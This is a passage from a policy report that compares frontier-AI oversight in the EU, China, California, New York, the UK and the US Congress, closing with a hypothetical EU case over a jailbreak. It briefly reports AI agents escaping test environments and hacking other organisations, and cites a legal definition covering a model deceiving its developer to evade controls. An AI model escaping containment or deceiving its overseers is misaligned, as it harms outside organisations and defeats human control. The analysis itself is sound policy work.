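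The Commission first used its new powers to request information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests went out on August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests by August 26. Mätzler described supervision before August as very cooperative and took the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expected developers to have their documents ready.

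Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said it had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the copyright questions. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work, because Virkkunen thought the models had become hard to assess without much expertise and time.

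In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6.

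The companies have a serious defence, because the incidents happened during testing and lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The research exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to get out. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which fits the wording about risks from a model's development fairly well. The Commission's case would be stronger for any model already on sale in Europe when the incident happened, since the exemption covers only work before a model reaches the market.

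Both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of one under the Act. If proceedings follow, other developers may conclude that disclosing incidents leads to investigation. But a company isn't doing the regulator a favour by making a report the law requires, and exempting anything it discloses would let it escape responsibility for serious carelessness. The outcomes of the cases, including whether the Commission accepts commitments or imposes fines, will better show how cooperation affects its decisions.

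### China's assessment and filing rules

China comes closer than the EU to licensing AI services. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The measures don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China.

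The company, or an assessor it hires, runs the tests and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the file, usually try the model themselves, and pass the case to the national office. A company generally waits for this process to finish before it opens the service to everyone, so the regulator can stop a launch by not accepting the filing. After launch, if a company refuses to correct a violation, the regulator can order it to suspend the service.

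The technical requirements that China's standards committee published in 2024 are unusually specific. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The questions in this last set are deliberately sensitive, so the 5% limit doesn't apply to refusals of ordinary requests.

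Most of the 31 risks in the Chinese rules concern content, such as attacks on the political system, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. A model could pass the assessment and still be very good at breaking into networks. The rules therefore don't replace the kind of capability test that CAISI and its British counterpart ran on Kimi K3.

The filing is compulsory, so a company gains nothing from it except permission to operate. Under China's general law on administrative penalties, however, officials must give a lighter penalty to a company that confesses a violation they didn't know about or reduces the harm it has caused. As in American export law, this credit for cooperation applies to penalties for violations. It doesn't entitle a developer to a quicker or more lenient review of its next model.

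### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe the role outside evaluators played.

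No state official tests the model or approves its release. The law also requires developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from internal use of their models, so some oversight begins before a public launch. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

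Amazon's June finding would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident. The definition covers events such as actual harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. It doesn't cover a user who gets past a filter without hurting anyone. Even if the finding had counted, the state would have had no power to take Fable 5 off the market.

Under SB 53, a developer can meet California's incident-reporting duty through one kind of cooperation with federal authorities. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. To qualify, the developer has to declare that it will follow that document and then do so. In principle, the document could be voluntary federal guidance.

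New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

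The original ban would have let New York punish a reckless launch. But the developer would still have been the first to judge which risks were unreasonable, and the state had no testing institute to check that judgement. The amended law requires less of developers and is much easier to enforce, because an official can see whether a company published a document or reported on time.

### The United Kingdom

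UK AISI is one of the most experienced testing bodies, but no AI law gives it powers over developers. It cannot require them to hand over a model, set standards that bind them or prevent a release. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but the institute still depends on developers' agreement.

The benefits to a developer are mostly technical. It receives detailed reports of weaknesses from people who are good at finding them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and it can tell customers that a government institute has tested its safeguards. Neither benefit gives it any legal protection. The institute cannot punish companies, so a developer also risks less by showing it an embarrassing fault, which may be one reason developers have shared so much with it.

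One weakness of the arrangement is that the institute depends on decisions made elsewhere. It lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June when the US government restricted them, and no British law could have restored that access.

### Bills in Congress

The US federal government has no equivalent of these laws, although senators have proposed much stricter ones. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

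The Energy Department is a sensible choice in some ways, since its laboratories have staff with security clearances, powerful computers and long experience with nuclear secrets. It has less experience judging consumer software. The bill would also make cooperation compulsory, so developers would gain little from it beyond avoiding the penalty. They would have no assurance about how officials would treat any faults found.

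In September 2026, Democrats Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting 18 days, the length of the June controls, would cost at most $4.5 million under this bill and at least $18 million under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The largest developers could afford either, but the EU's 3% ceiling is a more serious threat to them because it grows with the company.

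Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Both lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democratic control of the new Congress should make hearings and committee votes easier to get. A bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

### The systems compared

| System | Required assessment before release | Who assesses | Who can stop a model | What cooperation earns |
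|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Systemic risks | Developer, with outside evaluators under the code; AI Office can evaluate | Commission | Binding commitments can close a case; commitments count when setting fines |
| China | Mostly content risks of public services | Developer or hired assessor, then regulators | Cyberspace Administration | Lighter penalties for confessing violations or reducing harm |
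| California | Catastrophic risks, under the developer's own framework | Developer | Nobody under SB 53 | Following a designated federal scheme can replace state incident reporting |
| New York, from 2027 | Similar to California | Developer | Nobody under the RAISE Act | No set credit |
| UK | None by law | UK AISI, by agreement | Nobody under an AI law | Technical help |
| US federal government | None by law | CAISI and other agencies, by agreement | Commerce, through export controls | No published rule |
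| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Tests in a federal programme | Energy Department | A developer outside the programme could not lawfully deploy | No set credit |

### The June fault under the EU procedure

Suppose that in early 2027 Amazon's researchers find a similar jailbreak in a new Anthropic model sold in Europe, and Anthropic and the regulators disagree about how serious it is.

1. **The report.** Amazon could lodge a formal complaint, because the Act gives that right to companies that build a general-purpose model into their own systems. It would have to allege that Anthropic had broken the Act. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts could also send the AI Office an alert. Anthropic itself might have no duty to report the jailbreak, since a "serious incident" under the Act involves actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property.

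2. **The questions.** The AI Office would ask Anthropic for its own tests of the technique and its records of the classifier's performance. Anthropic would know the legal basis, the purpose and the deadline, and would risk a fine for a misleading answer. It could use a structured dialogue to explain why it thought the finding minor, as it tried to do by phone on June 12.

3. **The test.** If the answers left doubt, the office could consult the AI Board and evaluate the model with its filters on and off. Its experts could also try Amazon's prompts on harder flaws, the test that was missing from the June dispute.

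4. **An urgent ban, if necessary.** The Commission could order the model off the EU market while it investigated, but it would need prima facie evidence of an infringement. A jailbreak alone is weak evidence, because the Act requires developers to mitigate risks and no developer can prevent every jailbreak. The case would be much stronger if the test had shown expert-level hacking abilities behind a simple prompt and Anthropic had refused to act.

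5. **The commitments.** Anthropic could offer a new classifier. The Commission might ask for it to block reworded versions of the technique as well as the original, and for outside experts to confirm the result by a certain date. It could then make these terms binding and close the matter. If the fault turned out to be trivial, it could also drop the case without any commitments.

6. **Measures and fines.** If the talks failed, the Commission could demand mitigation or withdrawal. A refusal could lead to preliminary findings, at least 21 days for Anthropic's reply, and a fine that the EU's Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase.

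Everything except the urgent ban would probably take longer than the 18 days of the June controls. The period for replying to preliminary findings alone is 21 days. European customers could keep using the model during the process if the fault were as minor as Anthropic maintained. If it were dangerous, they and any attackers would have the model for weeks unless the Commission used its interim power on incomplete evidence.

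A ban would also affect different people, because it would apply to the EU market and not to foreign nationals. Anthropic could therefore block users by location, which is imperfect but does not require checking their nationality. A French engineer in San Francisco could keep using the model, and so could customers in Canada.

The procedure is less suited to the dispute over Mythos 5's customers. The AI Act regulates the risks of a model and leaves national security to the member states, so the Commission could require Anthropic to vet its customers to mitigate risk. The Commission would find it much harder to justify removing one telecommunications company from Anthropic's customer list because of suspected ties to China.
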